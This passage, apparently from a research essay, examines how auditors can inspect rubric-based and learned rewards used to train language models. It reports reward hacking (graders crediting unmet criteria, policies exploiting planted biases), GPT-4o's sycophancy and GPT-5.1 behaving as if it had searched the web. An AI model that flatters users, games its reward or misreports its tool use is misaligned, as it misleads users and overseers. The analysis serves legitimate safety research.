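$$\hat\alpha_j = \text{clip}\Big(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{\sqrt{v_j+\epsilon}}{\bar g},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\Big)$$

where $\bar g$ is the weighted average of $\sqrt{v_j+\epsilon}$ over the category, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and "clip" keeps the result between the two limits. After each pass, the factor moves a fifth of the way to its target.

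For example, a category might have two criteria, one of weight 5 that every response meets and one of weight 2 that half of them meet. Their target multipliers are 0.67 and 1.5. If the verdicts kept this pattern, the effective weights would drift towards 3.35 and 3, and the first criterion's share of the category would fall from 71 to 53 percent. The lower limit keeps some weight on saturated criteria, so they still guard against backsliding, but less strongly.

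In replays on the sampled responses, the reweighting moved 8 to 12 percentage points of pressure away from saturated and dead criteria. Most of the waste remained, as the limits more or less guarantee. The trained policies improved modestly. Across six combinations of policy and dataset, POW3R scored 1.6 to 3.1 points higher than a plain weighted sum and 0.8 to 2.2 higher than a sum with balanced categories, on 100-point scales. Each figure is an average of three runs, but the results tables don't report the spread between them. On one policy, POW3R reached a validation score of 46 percent at step 83, while the plain sum took until step 249.

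A later comparison suggests a smaller gain. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which borrows a statistical model from educational testing, reports that its reward beat ordinary group-relative training by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8. That puts POW3R about 0.9 points ahead of the ordinary method. The same experiment shows that the combining step can matter in ways a developer who read only the criteria would have no reason to expect. The paper's reward produced shorter responses than ordinary training in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset, with typical lengths 11 to 48 percent lower depending on the policy.

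In POW3R, Tyagi and colleagues keep the human weights as the standard for evaluating the finished policy, so the published rubric still describes what they want. But an inspector can't recompute a particular training reward from the rubric alone, because the weights behind it differ between prompts and change during training. The inspector would need the factors from that stage of the run, which are easy to save because the method already computes them. Tyagi and colleagues also warn that the factors come from the grader's verdicts, so a consistent bias in the grader would affect the weights as well as the scores.

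*MetaRubric* uses the policy's errors to revise the wording of criteria and reweight groups of them during training, while trying to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require. Someone who approved the rubric before the run would have to read it again afterwards to know what the policy had been trained on.

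## Do readable criteria help auditors or falsely reassure them?

An auditor with a rubric and a log of verdicts has more information than one who sees only a number. The auditor may also stop investigating sooner, because a log in which the policy meets more criteria each week looks like evidence that training works. Most of the evidence that readable criteria help comes from developers who traced an unwanted behaviour back to a reward. The evidence for false reassurance comes mainly from training runs in which rubric scores rose while the responses got worse.

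### Faults that developers traced to a reward

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

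The added signal came from people's reactions, so auditors had no criterion to read. A one-line description of the signal might still have made them worry about sycophancy, since people tend to like agreement and OpenAI had already discussed that risk in GPT-4o. But each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the fault probably lay in the combination, which someone reviewing the signals one at a time would miss.

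OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But no evaluation before the launch checked for it, so this readable standard had no effect on the decision to release the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its tests and a small user trial looked good. It later said the release was the wrong call.

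A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported a less serious fault that was harder to find. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept rising in later models. Users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

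OpenAI doesn't state whether the reward that favoured goblins was a written criterion or a learned model. The personality's instructions ask for "playful use of language", and someone who read them before training might have predicted whimsy but not goblins. OpenAI could see which reward signal favoured the odd outputs because it kept the signals separate. That would work even if each signal were an unexplained number.

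Reading the reward could also have misled an auditor about where to look. OpenAI applied it only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's outputs were then used in later fine-tuning, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

A third OpenAI case is less well documented. Jayjader, a user of the forum network Lemmy, quotes OpenAI as writing that a training bug in GPT-5.1 "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use". The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.1 Thinking did this and classes the behaviour as deceptive. If the quote is accurate, the intended reward may have looked sound to a reader, with the error only in the code that computed it.

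Mu and colleagues provide two more cases. In the first, the policy trained with the learned reward model refused every harmless prompt. On a set of such prompts, that reward model gave refusals almost the same average reward as helpful answers. Nobody could have seen this by reading the network, but anyone who scored some refusals could have found it before training. In the second, the policy was trained with their named criteria, which described the right style for soft refusals, but with the default settings it wrote them in a poor style. The researchers fixed this by raising the number of prompts that called for soft refusals from about a quarter of the number of harmless prompts to about the same number.

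| Fault | Source of the reward | Could reading it in advance have revealed the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | User ratings, combined with other signals | Only as a suspicion |
| Goblins | A reward for a playful personality, written or learned | Probably not |
| Browser used as a calculator | A bug, with the kind of signal unstated | Not from the intended reward |
| Refusing every harmless prompt | A learned reward model | No, but a simple scoring test could |
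| Poor style in soft refusals | Named criteria and a learned helpfulness model | No, the prompt mix was at fault |

Reading the reward would not clearly have prevented any of the five. This is weaker evidence against readable criteria than it looks, because developers write about the faults that got through and rarely about a bad criterion that someone noticed and deleted from a draft rubric. Mu and colleagues give an example of a fault that a reader might catch. When judging responses to people considering self-harm, some of their annotators favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which is useless to users elsewhere. A written criterion such as "gives the hotline number" would have the same fault, but a colleague in another country could spot it quickly.

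### Credit for criteria that the response doesn't meet

*Reward hacking* means earning a higher reward in ways that don't serve the reward's purpose. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates two causes. The grader may credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may be incomplete even if the grader applies it correctly.

To measure the first cause, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained on each set twice, once with GPT-4o mini grading the responses and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

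Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly started to credit and calculated the share that all three reference models rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria on all test prompts. For each criterion, $w$ is its weight, $N$ is 1 if the training grader newly credits it, and $J$ is 1 if all three reference models reject it. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three reference models reject 39 of them, the rate is 39 percent.

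| Training run | Grader's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o mini, almost two thirds of the policy's latest gains came from credits that no reference model would have given. An agreement rate of 83 percent is less reassuring than it sounds because training concentrates on the other 17 percent. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

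The researchers sorted 53,447 of these mistaken credits into three kinds. The examples below are invented and use the earlier question about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner.

- *Partial satisfaction* (36.0 percent) means that the response meets only part of a criterion. The criterion asks for a bleeding warning and a safer painkiller, and the response gives only the warning.
- *Implicit content treated as explicit* (34.6 percent) means that the grader fills in something the response never states. The response says to ask a pharmacist, and the grader credits it with warning about bleeding.
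- *Imprecise matching* (29.4 percent) means that the grader accepts a related claim or the right general topic. The criterion asks how ibuprofen affects platelets, and the response says only that the two drugs can interact.

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of kinds was nearly identical.

The instructions were meant to prevent the grader's most common error, which was marking a criterion as met when the response satisfied only part of it. They required the response to satisfy every part, with an exception for lists of examples, and asked for an explanation with each verdict. When the grader still made this error, an auditor reading the log would find a sensible criterion, a mark showing that the response met it, and a written reason. The auditor would have to reread the response to discover that half the required content was missing.

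HealthBench gives some outside confirmation. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter, which doesn't match its scores). With gpt-oss-120b, the policy reached 0.319 and stayed near that score. The reference panel is also fallible, since it agrees imperfectly with human experts, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

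### A planted bias that the rubric doesn't mention

In real training runs, nobody knows the true quality of the responses or exactly what the grader is biased towards. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding the bias themselves. One grader scored each response against the rubric. A second checked for one irrelevant feature, such as praise for the response within the response, and returned $b = 1$ if it found it and 0 if not. The policy trained on

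$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

The experiments tested bonuses for four features (particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format) on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Typically, the biased reward kept climbing while the clean one stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8. Training without a bias raised this to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

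The rubric was the same in the clean and biased runs, so auditors could not have told them apart by reading it. They might have done so by reading a log of individual responses. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches such logs for signs of reward hacking, using only the prompts, responses and scores.

In the study, the policy also began exploiting features sooner when those features happened to accompany good responses early in training. Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. This is a problem for auditors, because a bias is hardest to see when it coincides with quality. The half-point bonus limits how far these results apply, since it is probably a much stronger bias than most graders have.

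### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

Even a perfect grader can't penalise a fault the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three reference models compared the policy from the stronger medical run with the untrained policy. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when they judged without it.

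The table shows the average ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the cause is what rubrics ask for. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 percent went to criteria about avoiding something, such as false statements. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first type and slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 percent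 for the second. Its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

A hypothetical rubric shows how every verdict can be right while the responses get worse. It has ten equally weighted criteria, of which nine require particular content and one requires that the response contain no false medical statement. Before training, a 300-word answer includes five of the nine items and makes no mistakes, so it scores 0.6. After training, a 900-word answer includes eight items and makes one false statement, so it scores 0.8. It would still score 0.8 with four false statements, because a response can fail the correctness criterion only once. Each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion. An auditor who compares the logs sees the number of satisfied criteria rise from six to eight.

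The paper's data fit this account but don't prove it. For a given prompt, responses that met more of the content criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria a response met (−0.01). So these responses probably contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. The paper doesn't include the obvious experiment of giving more weight to criteria about errors and training again.

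Part of the disagreement behind the 78.4 percent figure is between two written standards. The judges without the rubric still had instructions, which told them to rate the five qualities in the table, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. Those instructions put much more weight on brevity and accuracy than the rubric did. That doesn't excuse the rubric, since patients presumably want short, accurate answers too. But no person judged the responses, so the result is better evidence that the standards conflict than of how much worse the responses became.

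On HealthBench, where 22.5 percent of the weight went to avoiding faults, the conflict was milder. Excluding ties, the reference models chose the trained policy's response on 68 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the untrained policy's on 57 percent without it. HealthBench is itself a rubric, so the high score of the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b doesn't show whether its responses improved overall.

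A stronger grader still helped. Without the rubric, overall quality fell more than twice as much in medicine, and about five times as much in science, after training with GPT-4o mini as after training with the stronger grader. Other work tries to fix the rubric or change how training uses it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in generated rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at every step so that the policy doesn't train on a fixed rubric. An auditor of such a run would need a record of which criteria were active at each step.

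### When the training grader is also the evaluator

Auditors can also be falsely reassured if they evaluate the finished policy with the same grader that supplied its training reward. If the policy has learned to exploit that grader's mistakes, the evaluation will count those exploits as successes. In the runs with GPT-4o mini, the training grader's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so a developer who watched only that reward would have seen no reason to stop training.

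Mu and colleagues did this in part. They reused the grader's yes-or-no checks, without the fitted weights, to score their policies automatically on prompts they had not trained on. The table shows these scores next to the blind human labels from their main comparison, which used different prompts.

| Training signal | Safe: people | Safe: automated | Harmless prompts answered: people | Harmless prompts answered: automated | F1: people | F1: automated |
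|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 87.0% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 99.0% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| With the rule-based reward | 97.3% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

Automated grading and human evaluation rank the three policies in the same order on F1. The automated scores are a little lower for all three, so the grader did not simply inflate the score of the policy trained with it. However, that policy's safety gain over the helpfulness-only policy was larger under automated grading, at 7.0 points compared with 3.6 under human evaluation. The two evaluations used different prompts, which could explain some of the difference.

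A better comparison uses the 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, on which three automatic tools rated all the policies. The rule-based reward raised the share of safe responses by 26.7 points according to the training grader, 22.2 according to OpenAI's moderation model, and 9.5 according to Llama Guard 2. All three rated the policy trained with the rule-based reward 95 to 96 percent safe, but the training grader rated the baseline 69 percent safe, while Llama Guard 2 rated it 86 percent safe. Llama Guard 2 may be more lenient, but the gain measured by the training grader is still nearly three times as large. The moderation model isn't fully independent either, because the researchers had used it to select prompts and filter the synthetic responses.

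Mu and colleagues acknowledge that "there may still be correlated errors" from reusing the grader. In its defence, they cite their additional evaluations and the grader's high accuracy on their 518 labelled responses. The accuracy figure is the weaker defence because they had tuned the grader's prompts on those responses. The human labels from the additional evaluations are a good defence for safety and over-refusal, but they don't cover the style of refusals, for which the paper reports only the grader's judgements. On the mid-sized policy, the grader judged 76.7 percent of hard refusals ideal after training with the rule-based reward and 93.8 percent after training with human ratings, so in that case its scores were higher for the competing method.

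Developers can avoid the problem by adding a second evaluator. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* scores the policy on unfamiliar prompts with both the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family. It then tracks the fraction of criteria that only the training grader marks as met, along with the gap between the two graders' scores. If the two model families share an error, the gap will be small and falsely reassuring.

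Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's own instructions, have it write ten responses to each prompt, and compute how probable those responses are with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being shown it, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. In all four runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, $\Delta$ stalled midway through training while the grader's own reward kept rising. $\Delta$ measures whether the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it would not reveal an incomplete rubric.

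### Experiments on people who read explanations

None of these studies tests what an auditor does with the extra information. Research on human decision-making is the nearest substitute, and its results are discouraging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some people could see how the model calculated them. The model used either two features or eight.

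People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped. When the model made a sizable mistake, they were less able to notice and correct for it, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This result bears strongly on rewards because the displayed calculation was exactly the one the model used, while a grader's rationale may not match how it reached its score.

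In 2021, Bansal and colleagues studied people who classified the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the team more accurate.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of checking. In five studies with 731 participants, most of them about solving mazes, people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when checking the explanation took little effort compared with doing the task themselves, or when a correct answer paid more. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. Such a critique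 points to a specific fault, which the reader can then look for.

Applied to rewards, these results suggest that readable criteria help auditors more when the verdicts are easy to check. An auditor can check whether a refusal contains an apology by reading one line. Checking whether a 900-word medical answer is accurate takes almost as long as grading it from scratch, so the auditor will be tempted to accept the logged verdict. Graders also apply these hard-to-check criteria least reliably.

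Auditors have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. The participants mostly judged one case at a time and had no particular reason to expect an error, whereas an auditor's job is to find faults, and an auditor can edit a response and score it again. But an auditor may face hundreds of thousands of verdicts and can read only a few. Rushed auditors with a tidy dashboard may behave much more like the participants who priced apartments than like investigators.

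### A trial that would decide the matter

Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial with people who audit rewards. Anthropic's auditing game came closest, but its teams examined a policy rather than a reward, and it didn't compare teams with and without a readable reward.

A useful trial would recruit people who train or evaluate language models, split them into three groups, and give each person several rewards to audit. The groups would audit the same rewards in the same amount of time, and everyone could score new responses. One group would see only total scores. Another would also see the criteria, weights and verdicts, and the third would see all of that plus the grader's rationales.

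The researchers would plant a fault in the rubric of some rewards, such as no penalty for false statements. Others would have a sound rubric but a biased grader, perhaps one that gives extra credit for self-praise. A few would have no planted fault, since a group that reports problems everywhere would otherwise look very successful. Each auditor would name the fault, if any, and state how confident they were that they had found everything important.

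Readable criteria will probably help people find faults in the rubric, and the trial would measure how much. The rewards with biased graders matter more for testing false reassurance. If people who saw criteria and verdicts found fewer of the graders' biases than people who saw only scores, and were more confident that the reward was sound, the readable record would have misled them. If they found at least as many, the worry from the apartment experiments wouldn't apply here.

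The trial would need about 97 people per group, if each audited a single reward, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 60 percent of auditors finding a fault. Having each person audit eight rewards would reduce that number considerably, though less than eightfold, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Wang and colleagues have published the code for their biased graders, which would provide the trial with faults of known cause and size.

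## What an audit of each kind of reward requires

In a trial like that, the researchers would give the auditors everything they needed. In other audits, auditors depend on what the developer recorded during training and what it lets them run. They can use the five questions for an inspector to work out what to request, but the requests differ for a rule-based reward, a generative reward model and a learned reward model that outputs only a score.

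### Records, access and labour

| | Rule-based reward | Generative reward model | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which criteria count, and for how much? | Text and version of every criterion; weights at every stage of the run | The principles or rubric in each critique, counted over thousands of judgements | No list exists; the preference data and annotators' instructions are the nearest thing |
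| How did the grader judge? | Grader's name and version, its full prompt, raw verdicts; reversal tests | Model version and settings, every critique including discarded ones; tests that cut off or reverse a critique | Model version; scores for responses before and after an edit |
| On what evidence? | Everything the grader saw, such as a reference answer; deletion tests | The same, plus the passages each critique cites | The exact text the model read; deletion tests |
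| How did the verdicts become one number? | The formula, any caps, and the score of any learned reward model in the sum | The rule for extracting and averaging scores; any second model that selects critiques | There are no verdicts to combine; the scale of the scores |
| Is the result what the designers wanted? | Outputs of the trained policy, judged by people or an independent grader | The same | The same |
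| Access | The logs, and permission to run the grader | The model, restarted from an edited critique | Permission to score new text; the weights, for reading features |
| Rough labour | 21 criteria with 50 reversals each: 90 hours | 300 critiques: 50 hours | 20 suspected biases with 50 edits each: 85 hours |

The hours are rough guesses that assume a person takes five minutes to write or confirm an edited response and ten minutes to check a critique against the responses it judges.

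Auditing a rule-based reward requires the longest list of records because a developer can change each part of the reward separately. If someone rewords a criterion or adds a line to the grader's prompt halfway through a run, the verdicts from before and after the change are based on different instructions. The log also has to include every response in a group, since the trainer uses only the differences in reward within the group. One pass through 20,000 prompts, with 16 responses to each and 20 criteria, produces 320,000 responses and 6.4 million verdicts, which would fit on a laptop. If the total reward includes a learned reward model's score, the auditor needs that score for each response and has to audit the model as well.

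One advantage of learned reward models is that a developer can store the model as a file and score the same response again years later. Many developers instead rent their grader from another company, which may update or withdraw it, and then nobody can rerun a verdict. Sunkavalli found that strictness shifted between model versions, which suggests that a newer version would be a poor substitute.

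To cut off or reverse a generative reward model's critique, the auditor must be able to restart the model partway through its own text, which a commercial interface may not allow. If developers discard some of the critiques, as DeepSeek did in its strongest version, the auditor also needs the discarded critiques and the scores used to reject them.

Each test takes similar labour for a rule-based reward and a learned reward model, but the auditor of a learned model has to work out what to test. They can find candidates by distilling a rubric from the model's choices or examining its internal features. The auditor of a rule-based reward already has a list of criteria to test, but should also test for some suspected biases, because a grader can favour things that no criterion mentions. Since the criteria add to what the auditor has to check, a thorough audit of a rule-based reward takes about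 175 hours on these assumptions, roughly twice as long as an audit of a learned reward model.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor checks $n$ randomly chosen cases and finds no fault. If the true fault rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

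The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 60 clean cases, the auditor can say the fault rate is probably below 5 percent, and with 300 clean cases, below 1 percent. If one of the 300 cases has a fault, the bound rises to 1.6 percent.

An auditor of a rule-based reward with 20 criteria might take 300 responses and check all 6,000 verdicts. An auditor of a learned reward model might take 300 pairs of responses and check whether the one with the higher score is better. If a narrow verdict takes 15 seconds to check and a pair of long answers takes five minutes, both audits take 25 hours.

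If neither auditor finds a fault, the first can conclude that fewer than 1 percent of responses contain a wrong verdict, and the second can conclude that the model puts fewer than 1 percent of pairs in the wrong order. The 6,000 verdicts don't count as 6,000 independent cases, because a grader that misreads one response may get several criteria wrong. Even if the verdicts were independent, the bound of 0.05 percent would apply to the average across the 20 criteria, so one criterion could still be wrong 1 percent of the time if the other 19 were perfect.

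Checking each criterion separately is more useful when the grader makes mistakes. If it gets each criterion wrong 0.5 percent of the time, the first auditor should find about 30 wrong verdicts, each attached to a named criterion. Checking only the total score would miss most of them, because one wrong verdict out of 20 rarely changes which of two responses scores higher.

A criterion can show no errors by luck. If all 20 criteria had a true error rate of 1 percent, each would have a 5 percent chance of showing no errors in 300 checks, and the chance that at least one showed none would be about 64 percent. When only some criteria show no errors, an auditor who wants an upper bound on the error rate that holds for all of those criteria at once should use $6/n$, which is 2 percent here.

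These bounds also assume that the auditor notices every fault. An auditor who catches only half of them, which seems possible with 900-word medical answers, has to double the bound. Samples without faults will be unusual anyway. The best grader that Mu and colleagues tested disagreed with their labels about 6 percent of the time, and at that rate 300 checks of a criterion would include about 19 errors.

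### Why rare faults escape both audits

Suppose the reward overrates one kind of response, and the policy writes that kind once in every 1,000 responses. A random sample of 300 responses has a 74 percent chance of including none, whether the auditor checks 20 criteria or one score per response. An auditor would need to check about 3,000 responses, or spend 250 hours at the same pace, for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

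Even a fault this rare can become common during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard formula for the policy that training would reach if it optimised the reward perfectly:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\tilde R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the untrained policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\tilde R$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the trainer penalises the policy for moving away from where it started. The share of overrated responses rises from 0.1 percent to 13 percent if they score $5\beta$ higher than the others, and to 52 percent if they score $7\beta$ higher.

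The auditor can improve the odds of finding the fault by using the reward to choose the sample. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the auditor keeps the one with the highest reward. With 64 responses per prompt, about 6 percent of prompts will produce at least one of the overrated kind. If these responses always score highest, about 19 of the 300 responses that the auditor reads will show the fault. The reward has to score 19,200 responses to produce this sample. Best-of-N finds only faults that raise the reward, so the auditor would also have to read some of the lowest-scoring responses to find good ones that the reward wrongly marks down.

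### Correcting one bias can create another

After finding a bias, a developer will usually correct the reward and test it again. Lamparth and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a learned reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token to discourage long answers. They tried no penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, with four training runs for each.

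| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | unchanged | unchanged |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on trivia. Training without the penalty changed neither. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They attribute it to the features a reward wrongly favours tending to occur together, so that when a developer suppresses one, the policy starts to exploit another. The rise in confidence is small, though, and some of the lost accuracy may be a direct result of writing less. Either way, a developer who measured only length and multiple-choice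 accuracy would have judged the correction a success.

They also tested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. On one benchmark, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled responses to all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and for three of those the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Since a trainer compares only responses to the same prompt, an auditor should measure bias that way too.

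### What a fixed test set cannot show

Developers usually test a reward on a fixed set of prompts and responses that they collect before training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably show whether a correction helps or harms. This is true even if the auditor knows the *true reward* of every response in the set, meaning how good the response really is.

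Their proof uses responses with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters, but the reward adds up all three. The developer removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the test set. The proof compares four starting policies that differ only in how the features are correlated in their responses. The table shows the average quality and confidence after training, in standard deviations above the starting policy, with $\beta$ set to 1. The proof also works for a range of small values in place of the 0.1 in the third row.

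| Effect of the correction | Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Quality: original reward | Quality: corrected reward | Confidence: original reward | Confidence: corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Success with a side effect | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Bias substitution | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
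| Overcorrection | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Removing the length term helps if a policy's longer answers tend to be worse, because rewarding length then lowers quality. If its longer answers tend to be better, removing the term hurts, because it was raising quality by accident. The test set looks the same in all four cases because it contains other responses, in which length and quality are unrelated. Confidence falls in the third row, whereas it rose in the experiment, but Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an irrelevant feature as substitution if quality doesn't improve.

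The theorem compares training on a corrected reward with training on the original one. The same arithmetic shows that a fixed test set can't show whether training on a reward will help at all. Suppose the reward is quality plus twice the length. Training changes average quality by $1 + 2c$, where $c$ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting policy's responses, so quality rises by 2.5 if $c = 0.75$ and falls by 0.5 if $c = -0.75$. A test set in which length and quality are unrelated would give the same results in both cases.

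The result proves that such cases exist, but does not estimate how common they are in practice. It assumes that training optimises the reward perfectly and that the test set differs from what the starting policy writes. An auditor who knows $\beta$ and tests on the starting policy's own responses can use the formula above to predict the trained policy's average quality. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that this prediction is unreliable when the trained policy mostly writes responses that the starting policy rarely wrote. The overrated responses that occur once in 1,000 are an example.

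Some evidence suggests that the gap matters with real models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench trained the weakest policy. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting.

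### The same limit applies to written criteria

The theorem covers any reward that ends in a single number, and Lamparth and colleagues explicitly include rubric scores and generative reward models. Their training experiment used only a learned reward model, so the evidence for rubrics is less direct, but the argument carries over. A rubric might give points for thoroughness and accuracy, with a perfect grader and published weights. Whether training on it makes answers more accurate depends partly on whether the more thorough answers from the policy being trained tend to contain more mistakes. An auditor can't learn that from the criteria or from grades on another policy's responses.

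The medical policy that met more criteria while making more false statements is a likely example. A developer might respond by adding a criterion that limits answers to 300 words. Someone would then need to check whether the policy had started to omit warnings or hedges to save space, because the new criterion would measure only length.

### Repeating the audit on the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that auditors can tell the four cases apart by examining the outputs of two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. Auditors need to measure the true reward and every irrelevant feature that might have changed. The researchers recommend a short training run or best-of-N sampling, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.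 They also recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after a correction, because two reward models that rank every pair the same way can still train different policies.

This takes more work than running a benchmark because nobody has the true reward for real responses, so people have to judge a sample of them. The $3/n$ bound applies only to the distribution that was sampled, so a clean result on 300 responses before training gives no bound for what the policy writes at step 200. Checking 300 responses at each of ten checkpoints would take 250 hours at five minutes per response, so most developers will probably use a second grader to find suspicious cases and have people read only those.

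Written criteria make repeated audits easier to target. An auditor can compare each criterion's initial and current pass rates and concentrate on the criteria whose rates rose fastest, since the policy may have learned to exploit the grader on those. With a learned reward model, the auditor sees only that the score rose and has to look through the responses to find what changed.

Even a thorough audit covers only the features that someone thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues say that a good result shows "no substitution within the measured panel". Their method also compares averages, so it could miss a policy that became much more confident on half its answers and much less confident on the other half.

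### Audit rules adopted in 2026

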